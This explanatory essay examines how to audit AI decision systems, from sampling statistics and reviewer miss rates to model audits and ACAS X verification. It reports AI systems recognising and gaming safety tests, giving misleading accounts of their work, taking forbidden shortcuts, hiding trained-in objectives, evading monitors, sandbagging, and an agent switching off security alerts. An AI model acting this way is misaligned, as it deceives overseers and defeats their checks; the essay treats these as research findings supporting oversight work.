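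In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues instead multiply out the chance of model error at each step, which treats the errors as independent. With a 1% chance of error per hourly step, the probability of getting through a day without an error is 79%, and for a year it is practically zero. With a 1% chance of one shared error that is present from the start, the probability is 99% for both a day and a year. An operator who wants a year with no failures should prefer the shared risk, but one who can survive scattered failures and not a whole year of them should prefer the independent risk.

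If operators notice the first bad day and switch to the backup controller, the shared error causes at most 24 bad schedules, or 0.24 in expectation, while independent errors continue all year. A shared error is therefore preferable when failures are visible and reversible. It is much worse when damage builds up unseen, when the first failure is already a catastrophe, or when many operators rely on the same model. Neighboring grids often help each other in an emergency, but they may not be able to if the same missing variable has overloaded all of them on the same evening.

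Both cases are idealized. An error in the model usually affects only some outputs. For example, the grid model has no variable for maintenance, but it fails only on nights when a crew is working. Human reviewers' errors aren't independent, since people with the same training tend to overlook the same things. Still, a second reviewer might ask about the crew, whereas rerunning the verifier on the same model will give the same answer.

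One remedy is to build more than one model. *The Prover Is the Judge* suggests reviving N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program independently and compare the results. Cheap AI agents could make this affordable and let researchers test how often the versions share faults. For the grid, both models would have to certify each schedule. If people audited and maintained both in full, *C*, *u* and *v* would all double, and breaking even would take about 133,000 schedules, or 15 years instead of two. Auditing one model and checking the other only where the two disagree would take much less work, but the comparison would not reveal an error that both share, such as leaving out the maintenance crew.

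## What checking an AI system's decisions can establish

A person who reviews real schedules might catch an omission that both grid models share, such as the maintenance crews, if she looks at an hour when a crew is working. Suppose crews work during 60 of the year's 8,760 hours, and every schedule for those hours is bad. If the operator draws 438 schedules at random (5% of the year's total) and people judge each one, the chance that the sample misses all 60 bad schedules is about 5%.

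This is a sampling audit, which estimates the failure rate of all decisions from a random subset of them. Nobody needs to have thought of maintenance crews beforehand.

### What a clean sample shows

Let *p* be the share of bad decisions. A randomly drawn decision is good with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* decisions in a sample are good with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor rules out every *p* that would give a clean sample less than a 5% chance. The largest *p* she can't rule out solves

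*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* · ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p ≈ 3/n*

If an auditor samples 3,000 decisions and finds no bad ones, she can claim a failure rate below 0.1% at 95% confidence. This means that if the true rate were above 0.1%, fewer than 5% of samples this size would be clean. If she finds one bad decision, the bound rises to about 0.16%. To claim a failure rate below one in a million, she needs about three million clean decisions.

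Whether this is good enough depends on the specification. If the grid operator could accept 1% of schedules being bad, 300 clean reviews would be enough. At half an hour each, they would take 150 hours, far less than the 4,000 hours assumed for the model audit. But the invented specification allows only one overload in 240,000 schedules. Supporting a claim that the system meets that limit would require 720,000 clean schedules, which would take 82 years to produce at one an hour.

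### Reviewers who miss bad decisions

So far, every reviewer has recognized a bad schedule when she saw one. Suppose instead that reviewers miss a share *m* of the bad decisions they look at. A drawn decision then counts as bad with probability *p*(1 − *m*), and the same derivation gives

*p ≈ 3 / (n(1 − m))*

| Decisions reviewed, none flagged | Reviewers miss nothing | They miss half | They miss 90% |
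| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 438 | 0.7% | 1.4% | 6.8% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% |
| 720,000 | 1 in 240,000 | 1 in 120,000 | 1 in 24,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

A moderate *m* matters little, since missing half of the bad decisions only doubles the bound. But *m* is an average over the bad decisions the AI system actually makes. If they are all of a kind that nobody recognizes, *m* is 1, and a clean sample of any size is no evidence that bad decisions are rare.

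An auditor can estimate *m*, the share of bad schedules that reviewers miss, by planting bad schedules among the real ones. If reviewers catch 80 out of 100, *m* is about 20%, but only for the kinds of failure the auditor thought to plant.

A second reviewer helps less than they would if the two reviewers missed errors independently. With independent misses, two reviewers who each miss 20% of errors would both miss only 4%. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why separately written versions of a program don't fail independently. When one version fails on an input, the input is probably a hard one, so the other version is more likely to fail on it too. The same presumably applies to two human reviewers, and to a human reviewer paired with an AI assistant.

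On hard tasks, even specialists may struggle to judge an output, as the mathematicians did with OpenAI's October manuscripts. AI assistance can find errors that people would overlook, but people then have to believe what the AI reports. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes running Claude Fable 5.2, an AI system made by Anthropic, on tasks with tempting shortcuts. A grader marked some runs as cheating. After skimming them, peralice thought the grader had a bug, because the AI system's account of its work sounded so honest. A closer look showed that the numbers in the account differed slightly but materially from those in the code, so the grader was right and peralice had nearly overruled it. One anecdote can't give a value for *m*, but it shows that *m* depends on how long the reviewer looks and whether she reads the output or the AI system's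 description of it.

### Why testing runs out of time

Engineers faced the 3/*n* problem long before it arose for AI systems. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper, Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed at most a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour mission. At that limit, the mean time to failure is about ten billion hours, or more than a million years. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would still take 114 years, on average, to produce one failure.

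Such requirements aren't excessive. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over a 30-year lifetime.

Testers can go faster than real time if the system makes decisions slowly. For a program that receives one input an hour, Butler and Finelli calculate that tests lasting a tenth of a second each would cut the million years to about 32. The grid scheduler also makes decisions slowly, and its requirement is much looser. At a tenth of a second per test, a computer could run 720,000 test schedules in 20 hours. But as Butler and Finelli note, somebody also has to decide whether each answer is correct. At half an hour each, that would take 360,000 hours. The operator could use a simulator to check the answers, but a simulator of the grid is itself a world model that somebody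 would have to audit.

Fixing the errors that testers find doesn't solve the problem either. For one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed six bugs. Butler and Finelli calculate that even if that trend continued perfectly, testers would have to find 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so failure-free testing from before the fix no longer fully applies. This matters for AI systems, which developers often retrain and update.

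Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion with a Bayesian argument about what an observer should believe after a test. If she starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees *t* hours without a failure, she should give even odds that the next *t* hours will also be free of failures. She would therefore need to see a billion failure-free hours for her median time to the next failure to be a billion hours. If she needs a median of a million hours and can test for only a thousand, she more or less has to believe in the million-hour median before the test starts.

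A proof could justify such a belief, but Littlewood and Strigini note that a proof holds only for a formal description. In 1993 they thought that no method could validate ultra-high reliability in systems that depend on complex software. Their paper therefore supports the critics of testing but doesn't much help the supporters of proof.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level, even though it acknowledges that it is very hard to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

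### Sampling where the risk is

An auditor can learn more from the same number of reviews by choosing more of them from the hours when an overload would do most harm. Suppose these stressed hours, such as those during a cold snap, make up 5% of the year. A random sample of 438 schedules will include about 22 from stressed hours. If all 438 are fine, the bound is 0.7% for the year as a whole but 14% for stressed hours.

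She could instead draw 219 schedules from the stressed hours and 219 from the rest. If she finds no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate in stressed hours is 1.4%, a tenth of the earlier bound. The bound for the whole year rises to about 1.3% because she has checked fewer ordinary hours. If she does find failures, she has to weight them to account for how likely she was to draw them, or the stressed hours will make the AI system look worse than it is.

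The method depends on knowing which hours are risky, and that knowledge is a small, informal world model. If nobody thinks of maintenance nights as risky, the auditor will put them in the ordinary group, where she samples half as much as before.

### Extrapolating to failures nobody has seen

A sample with no failures also doesn't show how close the AI system came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the chance that a given query produces the bad behavior, which they call the query's elicitation probability. They did this by asking the same question many times or by reading probabilities directly from the AI system. The elicitation probability can be small but nonzero even for a query that an AI system almost always refuses.

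An auditor can then use the riskiest queries in a small sample to estimate roughly how risky the worst query in a much larger one would be. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The tenfold increase in queries has cut the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that every further tenfold increase does the same, so the exponent for the riskiest of 10,000 queries should be about 2.7, which is a probability of about one in 460. For the riskiest of 100,000, the probability should be about one in 60. An auditor who had seen nothing worse than one in 10,000 would therefore have good reason to worry about a large deployment.

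In mathematical terms, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*). If a share 1/*n* of queries score above ψ, they assume that in the tail

*log(1/n) = aψ + b*

for some constants *a* and *b*. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the sample and extend it. The motivation is extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, such as the highest flood in a century.

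They tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 generated queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings for this kind of forecast, 72% were that close, but some of the misses must have been large, because the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Underestimates of the risk are the dangerous mistakes here, and the simpler method made them 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method.

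They also tried less adversarial material, in which an AI system played one of many assigned roles while answering multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method.

This improves on 3/*n*, but it relies on being able to judge outputs quickly. For much of the work, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one specific output or keyword, which takes a single calculation. Rerunning the grid scheduler 100 times on each of 1,000 evenings would produce 100,000 schedules that someone would have to judge. Jones and colleagues also extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, and they assumed throughout that deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries.

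### Whether later decisions resemble the audited ones

Every bound so far depends on that assumption. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver intervening, from which one can conclude that its failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles. The formula above gives about 63% confidence in that claim, and 95% confidence would take three million miles. The larger problem is that other drivers may drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them, and the earlier miles would then no longer represent the conditions the cars face.

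Checking a random sample of last year's real schedules bounds last year's failure rate. Applying that bound to next year assumes that neither the grid nor the AI system will change in ways that affect it. Tests before deployment require a stronger assumption, because their cases don't come from real use. Littlewood and Strigini observed that the same operating system could be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that there was no way to calculate reliability in one environment from tests in another.

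AI systems can often tell when they are being tested, a difficulty that doesn't arise with aircraft software. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 AI systems to tell 413 test transcripts from 333 transcripts of real use. Each system's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest systems from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese AI systems went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level within months.

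These scores show what AI systems can do when asked directly, which Li and colleagues treat as an upper limit. They don't show whether the systems think about tests unprompted, or behave differently when they do. But evidence on both points has grown. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 spontaneously mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. For the later Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic looked at internal activity as well as words, and found that awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice in 43% of its automated audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier AI systems. cheema (2026) reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, and complains that Anthropic barely estimates how the behavior changed, or even in which direction.

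In an experiment by peralice, Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs in one environment. This fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.2's predecessor, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

OpenAI found the opposite when its researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six AI systems' behavior in a test of whether they respect warnings with their behavior in similar cases of real programming work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. They mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test cases and 5% to 24% of real ones. Their performance in the test seems to have depended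 mainly on what they thought it was for. They succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but 23% of the time when they took it for a test of resisting malicious instructions. The researchers caution that the test cases and real cases matched only approximately and that six systems is a small number.

So a test result can overstate or understate how well a system performs in real use. A gap of ten percentage points or more is also much larger than the statistical bounds. If the failure rate in real use could be 10%, it hardly matters whether 3,000 clean tests support a rate of 0.1% or 0.2%. Larger samples make the estimate more precise for the test but don't reduce the gap. Developers can make tests more realistic, but OpenAI warned that AI systems can recognize even simulations built from real conversations because of inconsistencies in the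 simulated tools. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic acknowledged in its 2026 risk report that AI systems may recognize tests more often than researchers can detect.

A sampling audit of real decisions largely avoids this. When the scheduler proposes tonight's plan, nobody has yet decided whether to review it, so the AI system can't tell from the situation whether the plan will be reviewed. It may know that people review some of its decisions, but it has to treat every decision as one they might review. However, the operator must let the AI system make real decisions before she can sample them. She can limit any damage by starting small, with a human approving each schedule.

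### Auditing the decision-maker

Auditors can investigate the AI system itself without waiting for bad decisions to turn up. This could reveal a problem that hasn't yet caused a failure, such as a hidden objective that affects behavior only in unusual circumstances.

Researchers test whether auditors can detect a hidden objective by deliberately training one into an AI system. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes an "auditing game" of this kind that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. One team trained an AI system to exploit known biases in the automatic scoring used in its training, and not to reveal that it was doing so. Other teams, who didn't know the objective, then looked for it using behavioral tests, analysis of the system's internals and searches of its training data. Several teams found it, but they relied heavily on samples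 of the training data, and the team without those samples failed. A grid operator who buys a scheduler from a supplier would probably also lack the training data, and so be in the same position as that team.

In a larger successor study, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human investigators with an AI agent. They trained 56 AI systems to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and to deny it when asked. The agent investigated each system and submitted ten guesses, and an audit succeeded if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58% when it also had the best additional tool, which used a second AI system to generate many varied prompts.

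Success depended heavily on how the developers had hidden the behavior. When they had instilled it with documents describing the behavior, the success rate with the best tool was above 80%. When they had used examples of the behavior and then trained the AI system hard not to confess, most of the tool's advantage disappeared. Tools for examining the system's internals helped on some of the easier targets but did worse overall than the best prompting tools. Some tools also produced good evidence that the agent failed to use or couldn't distinguish from noise.

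These numbers are hard to apply to real audits. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small AI system from 2025, and a current one would probably do better. On the other hand, it knew there was something to find and had ten guesses. All 56 targets had a hidden behavior, so the success rates don't measure false alarms about harmless AI systems. An audit that finds nothing also doesn't give a bound like 3/*n*, because the auditor wasn't sampling at random from a known population.

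Developers can also read an AI system's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. A 2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers called this a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that the chain of thought had become less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released AI system at the time, says that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and better able to control what the reasoning contains. When told to avoid detection, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught, and it sometimes got past internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

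These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the AI system to evade its monitors. OpenAI found no sign that the system hid reasoning in unrelated text. The company considers Astra better behaved than Sol, partly because Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior in a simulation of 54,000 internal programming tasks.

That last comparison needs the same caution as a clean sample, because the number of flags depends both on how often the AI system misbehaves and on the share of misbehavior the monitors miss (*m*). Hypothetically, if *m* had risen from 20% to 60%, the flags would have halved without any change in behavior. Better behavior may well explain most of the drop, since the monitors also see actions, which are harder to leave out than thoughts. But the number of flags alone isn't enough to tell, and OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods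 beyond reading the chain of thought.

### Failures that nobody modeled

Despite these limits, a decision audit can catch problems that a model audit would have to anticipate. Infobae reports that OpenAI found an agent had switched off security alerts. A user had told the agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent took this to include monitoring notifications. An auditor reading a world model of office software probably wouldn't think to look for a variable representing this misunderstanding. An auditor reviewing the agent's actions could see that the alerts were disabled without having anticipated why.

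An audit of real decisions covers the AI system together with everything it interacts with, including aging transformers, staff who take shortcuts and customers who behave oddly. If a mechanism causes bad outcomes often enough, they will show up in the sample even if nobody understands the mechanism. Some failures are also easy to judge. Line sensors record an overload when it happens, so *m* can be close to zero, but slow damage to equipment may go unnoticed for years.

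This makes decision audits useful even to an operator who relies on certificates. The verifier can't establish ε, the hourly chance that the model is wrong, but the operator can put an upper limit on how often model errors lead to overloads. If every schedule for a year had a valid certificate and no line overloaded, such errors occur in fewer than about one hour in 2,900, at 95% confidence and assuming that conditions stay the same. Audits like this would expose a seriously wrong model within months. The limit from one year is still about 80 times higher than the four in a million that the specification requires, and the operator would again have to wait 82 years to reach that figure through observation alone.

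## What a model audit does, and what it covers

The grid operator can't wait 82 years for observations to show whether the model is accurate enough, so someone has to examine the model itself. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to be auditable, but they don't describe an audit step by step. The steps below are ordinary modeling practice, applied to a small, invented part of the grid.

Forecasters expect a city to need 1,000 megawatts (MW) at 5 pm. Two power lines bring in electricity from outside, each able to carry 700 MW, and a local power station supplies the rest. The model allows demand to be up to 20% above or below the forecast, so it could reach 1,200 MW. If one line fails, the other has to carry everything the station doesn't supply. A schedule therefore survives the loss of a line if

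*g ≥ (1 + b) · F − R*

where *g* is the station's output, *F* is the forecast, *b* is the band around it (20%) and *R* is the rating of one line. With these figures, the station has to produce at least 500 MW.

### Scope and evidence

The auditor starts by writing down what the model is for and where it applies. Here, the purpose is to certify that hourly schedules won't cause overloads at temperatures between −10 and 35 °C. This step can reveal that the model was built for a different job, such as planning fuel purchases. A model built for that may use daily averages, which hide the 5 pm peak.

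A program must also be able to check the scope. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, observes that the world models AI systems learn often leave out operational assumptions and limits. If the temperature range appears only in a manual, the verifier will keep issuing certificates at 40 °C.

Next, the auditor traces every number to its source and records its date and the conditions under which it holds. The 700 MW rating might come from a test at 20 °C, but lines can carry less power in hot weather. The 20% band might be based on only three mild winters. This record helps the auditor find outdated and unsupported numbers, but not variables that were left out of the model.

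Even good records leave some gaps. *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) discusses groundwater models, which divide the ground into blocks that can be kilometers wide. People usually measure rock and soil properties at a much smaller scale, and they generally don't know how those measurements relate to a whole block. A grid modeler who scales up from a few hundred metered households to a city has a similar problem.

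### Units, equations and extreme conditions

The auditor then checks that the units in each equation agree. Suppose the model updates a battery's stored energy, in megawatt-hours, by adding its charging power, in megawatts. With hourly schedules the result is correct, because 100 MW for one hour is 100 MWh. If the operator switches to five-minute schedules, the same equation adds 100 MWh every five minutes, when the battery has gained only 8.3 MWh. The verifier would then certify schedules that rely on energy the battery doesn't have. A program can find most such errors if the modeler has labeled every quantity with its unit.

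An equation can have consistent units and still be wrong, so the auditor also solves simple cases by hand and compares the answers with the program's. For example, two identical lines should share the load equally. Oreskes and colleagues call this kind of comparison "benchmarking" and consider it a critical step in developing the code. But agreement shows only that the program solves its equations correctly, and the equations may still describe the world badly.

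Extreme inputs make useful tests because the right answer is often obvious. Suppose the station produces 1,600 MW while demand is only 800 MW. If one line fails, the other has to carry 800 MW out of the city, which is more than its rating. The formula above doesn't rule this out, because it sets a minimum for the station's output but no maximum. The missing condition is *g ≤ (1 − b) · F + R*, which limits output to 1,500 MW here. A reader could easily accept the original formula, since it looks right for the situation it was written for. The auditor can keep these tests and rerun them whenever the model changes.

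### Which assumptions matter most

The auditor can rank the assumptions by their effect by varying one input at a time. Raising the forecast by 10% increases the station's minimum output from 500 to 620 MW, lowering the line rating by 10% increases it to 570 MW, and widening the band by 10%, from 20% to 22%, increases it to 520 MW. This suggests checking the forecast first. But the ranking also depends on how wrong each number could plausibly be. If the right band could be 30%, the minimum could be 600 MW, and the band would matter nearly as much as the forecast.

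Varying inputs separately can also miss a bad combination. A heat wave raises demand and lowers the line rating at the same time. If both change by 10%, the station needs to produce 690 MW, more than either change alone would require. The auditor has to know that these changes coincide in order to test the combination.

### Bad schedules that pass

The auditor also has to look for schedules that meet the specification but that no sensible operator would accept. The auditor can have a planning program find the cheapest schedules the verifier will certify, then ask experienced operators to read them. One schedule might cut off a suburb at 5 pm, because a line carrying no power can't overload. Another might empty every battery by midnight, because the specification covers only that day. Each such schedule points to something missing from the specification or the model.

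This is again a decision audit, but a much smaller one. The operators might read 50 schedules chosen to expose flaws instead of 8,760 a year. Correcting a flaw removes every schedule that exploits it, but the operators can't be sure they have found all the flaws.

Finally, the auditor compares predictions with measurements that nobody used to build the model. She records the errors separately for different conditions, which might show that the forecast is 5% too low on Sundays. This test is easy to spoil. Oreskes and colleagues describe a practice in which hydrologists fit a model to part of their data and then "verify" it on the rest. The second comparison typically goes badly, so they adjust the model again, and the held-back data become part of the fitting.

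### Auditing the parts separately

A full grid model has many parts, including demand, weather, the network and the generators. Different people can audit different parts if the parts affect each other only through stated conditions. For example, the demand part can guarantee that demand stays between 800 and 1,200 MW, and the network part can guarantee that no line overloads if demand stays in that range. A demand specialist then doesn't have to understand power lines, but somebody must check that each guarantee is at least as strong as the assumption that relies on it.

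Dalrymple and colleagues call these conditions interface contracts and cite techniques for inferring them automatically for components that lack specifications. If someone revises a component and it still meets its contract, the audits of the other components remain valid.

The people responsible for two parts may understand the same contract differently. Zou warns that simulators, runtime monitors and safety cases may each encode a different interpretation of uncertainty. A forecaster might give 800 to 1,200 MW as the range that contains demand 95% of the time, while the network specialist treats that range as an absolute limit. Each specialist would approve her own part, yet demand would fall outside the range in one hour out of 20.

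Two parts can also depend on each other through something that neither includes. In the example, losing one line is harmless while the station is running. Losing the station is harmless while both lines work, because each line then carries at most 600 MW. But if a line and the station fail together, the remaining line overloads.

Suppose each failure affects one hour in 1,000. If the two are independent, they coincide in one hour in a million, well within the specification's limit of one in 240,000. Dalrymple and colleagues multiply failure rates in the same way for redundant safety components, also on the condition that failures are independent. But a cold snap could both bring down an icy line and freeze the station's gas supply. If the station fails during 1% of line outages, the two failures coincide in one hour in 100,000, and the schedule violates the specification even if the separate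 audits got both individual failure rates right.

Checking the interactions can take more work than checking the parts. A model with *m* parts has *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairs. Suppose each part takes 100 hours to audit and each interacting pair takes 10:

- With 20 parts that all interact, the parts take 2,000 hours and the 190 pairs take 1,900.
- With 40 parts that all interact, the parts take 4,000 hours and the 780 pairs take 7,800, so doubling the number of parts triples the work.
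- With 40 parts that each interact with only three others, there are 60 pairs, and the whole audit takes 4,600 hours.

Modular auditing therefore works best where engineers can keep the number of interactions between modules small. They can do this for control software, but in a power grid model, weather will affect demand, lines and generators however they divide the model.

### Cases too rare to sample

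This work provides coverage that sampling can't match. If a line and the station fail together in one hour in a million, that will happen about once every 114 years. A random sample of 438 hours has a 0.04% chance of including such an hour. The verifier accounts for this case in every schedule it checks.

The proof also doesn't have to check every possible level of demand. The flow on a line changes steadily with demand, so a schedule that is safe at both ends of the band is safe at every value in between. However, the proof doesn't establish how rare the double failure is. That figure still comes from the ledger and the assumption of independence.

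### Checking an aircraft collision-avoidance system

Researchers have applied this approach to ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to succeed the collision-avoidance system on today's large passenger aircraft. ACAS X warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them, for example, to climb or not to descend. Its designers used a probabilistic model of how two aircraft might move to compute a huge table of scores for each possible piece of advice. They wanted to prevent collisions while avoiding unnecessary alerts.

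*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) builds a separate model to check that table. In this model, the other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed. The pilot's own aircraft also flies straight horizontally, but its vertical speed can change. The pilot follows ordinary advice within five seconds, with a vertical acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity. The system knows the exact position and speed of both aircraft. The safety property is that the aircraft never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same time.

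For each kind of advice, the researchers worked out a safe region, a set of positions and speeds from which following the advice can't lead to such a near-collision. They proved the regions safe with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. They described each region in two ways, one easier to use in proofs and the other quicker to evaluate, and proved the two were equivalent.

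They then compared the safe regions with the table's advice at 648,591,384,375 points. Assuming a three-second delay, they found about 15 billion counterexamples (2.3%), where the table's advice was outside the safe region but other advice would have been inside it. The remaining 97.7% includes points where no advice was provably safe, so it isn't a safety rate.

In one counterexample, a pilot is approaching another aircraft head-on from 4,000 feet away. The other aircraft is 1,200 feet above her and descending at 3,000 feet per minute, while she is climbing at the same rate. If she keeps climbing, she will pass about 1,000 feet above it. But ACAS X tells her not to climb. She levels off, the other aircraft keeps descending, and about 20 seconds later they are 67 feet apart vertically. The table's inaccurate estimate of horizontal timing was a major cause, and the developers then worked to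 improve it.

The comparison also exposed a weakness in the researchers' own model. The model required each piece of advice to be safe even if the pilot followed it forever, but ACAS X can issue new advice every second. In tests of the full system, ACAS X resolved many of the counterexamples by changing its advice later.

In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues therefore extended the model to accept advice that the system could still correct. They tried 16 combinations of pilot delay and acceleration, and the check took about eight days on a ten-computer cluster. The number of counterexamples fell from around 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the combination. Most of the apparent failures had come from one assumption about what happens after the first piece of advice.

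Auditing the model was clearly easier here than judging the decisions, because the main assumptions fit on a page and nobody could review 648 billion pieces of advice. The system's developers still looked at individual counterexamples, but these had been found using the model. Ordinary testing also had some use, since the ACAS X team independently found a similar case in simulations, where advice not to climb led to a near-collision.

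The guarantee is also narrower than one might expect from the number of points checked. Jeannin and colleagues call their comparison a thorough test rather than a verification, because ACAS X interpolates between the points in flight. The best advice in the middle of a cell can differ from the best advice at every corner. They also checked only the table, not later adjustments such as those for how close the ground is.

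The assumption that the other aircraft flies in a straight line is defended on the grounds that most planes do so most of the time. But *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) says that earlier analyses severely restricted the other aircraft's maneuvers and that this limits their guarantees in practice. An auditor can find the straight-line assumption in minutes, but deciding whether it is acceptable requires knowing how pilots behave when another plane is coming at them. The same is true of the assumption that pilots follow the system's advice. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed air traffic control instead of the conflicting advice from the older collision avoidance system.

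Jeannin and colleagues suggest using the safe regions during flight to check each piece of advice and replace it if necessary. This would be a small version of the gatekeeper in guaranteed safe AI.

### What data can show about a model

Aircraft at least follow well-known equations of motion. Oreskes and colleagues concluded that nobody can verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system, such as the rock and groundwater around a nuclear waste site. By verification they mean showing that a model is true, which they argue is possible only in a closed system. The mathematics inside a model can be closed, but its inputs are never completely known, and unexpected influences can always intervene. They suspected that the same applied to many biological, economic and AI models. But Rykiel (1996) found that some ecologists and modelers called validation essential, while others called it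 impossible or thought that one could only show a model to be invalid.

Accurate predictions don't prove that a model is accurate, because two errors may cancel out. Suppose the grid model underestimates both the city's demand and its rooftop solar power by 100 MW on sunny afternoons. It will predict the flow on the lines correctly at those times. After dark, there is no solar power to offset the error in demand, so the city will need 100 MW more than the model predicts. A failed prediction shows that something is wrong, but it often doesn't show which assumption caused the error.

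Groundwater models also had a poor record. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies that compared earlier models' predictions with what had happened. None of the models had predicted accurately. Such models typically misrepresented how the system worked or left out later changes, and some rested on a few years of data that didn't cover the full range of natural conditions.

This rules out a proof that the grid model is true, but operators only need good reason to believe that it is accurate enough. Oreskes and colleagues accept that evidence can make a model more probable. Weisberg argues in *Validating Idealized Models* that standard theories of evidence are a poor guide to models that aren't meant to be truthful. The 20% band is a simplification of this kind.

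The grid is also easier to test than groundwater because each certificate covers one hour, so the operator can compare 8,760 predictions a year with measurements. But most of those hours are ordinary, and a model that predicts them well may still fail in a cold snap. Oreskes and colleagues therefore recommend testing a model under varied conditions, including some outside its planned use. Such tests help show where the model stops working, and passing them supports the ideas behind it.

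A sample of real hours can provide this variety and contains more information than a count of overloads. Grid operators don't have a detailed sense of how close they are to a blackout, according to AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*. If they compare the measured flow on each line with the predicted flow, they can discover that the model is wrong before anything overloads.

For example, the model assumes that a line is out of service in one hour in 1,000, or about nine hours a year. If maintenance crews take the line out for another 60 hours, the measurements will show about 69. A random sample of 438 hours would include three or four of those outage hours, while the model predicts fewer than one. During an outage, the remaining line might carry 500 MW instead of the usual 250, which is still below its rating, so an audit that counted only overloads would find nothing wrong. Comparing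 the measured outage hours with the prediction shows that the model is wrong about outages, and the auditor then has to find out why.

| | Sampling audit | Model audit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | Decisions made under conditions like those in the sample; rare cases only if the sample is very large | Every case the model describes, however rare |
| What drives the cost | The number of decisions to review and the time each one takes; a stricter safety limit requires a larger sample | The number of parts and interactions, and how often the world changes |
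| Main assumptions | Later decisions resemble the sample, and reviewers recognize bad ones | The equations, numbers and scope are accurate enough, and the specification captures what people mean by safe |
| Errors it can detect | Frequent failures that reviewers recognize, even if nobody knows the cause | Unit errors, unsupported numbers, loopholes in the specification and dangerous combinations of modeled events |
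| Errors it can miss | Rare failures, damage that isn't visible yet and problems that begin after the sample | Omissions, hidden dependence between parts and errors that cancel out in the available data |

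## How well people read formal models and specifications

An auditor can catch a loophole or an unsupported number only if she understands what she is reading. Many researchers assume she will, because every symbol in a formal specification has an exact definition. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) looked for evidence in papers on temporal logic, a family of notations for statements about what happens over time. They found 25 papers that claimed people could interpret such specifications, none of which had tested the claim on anyone other than its authors.

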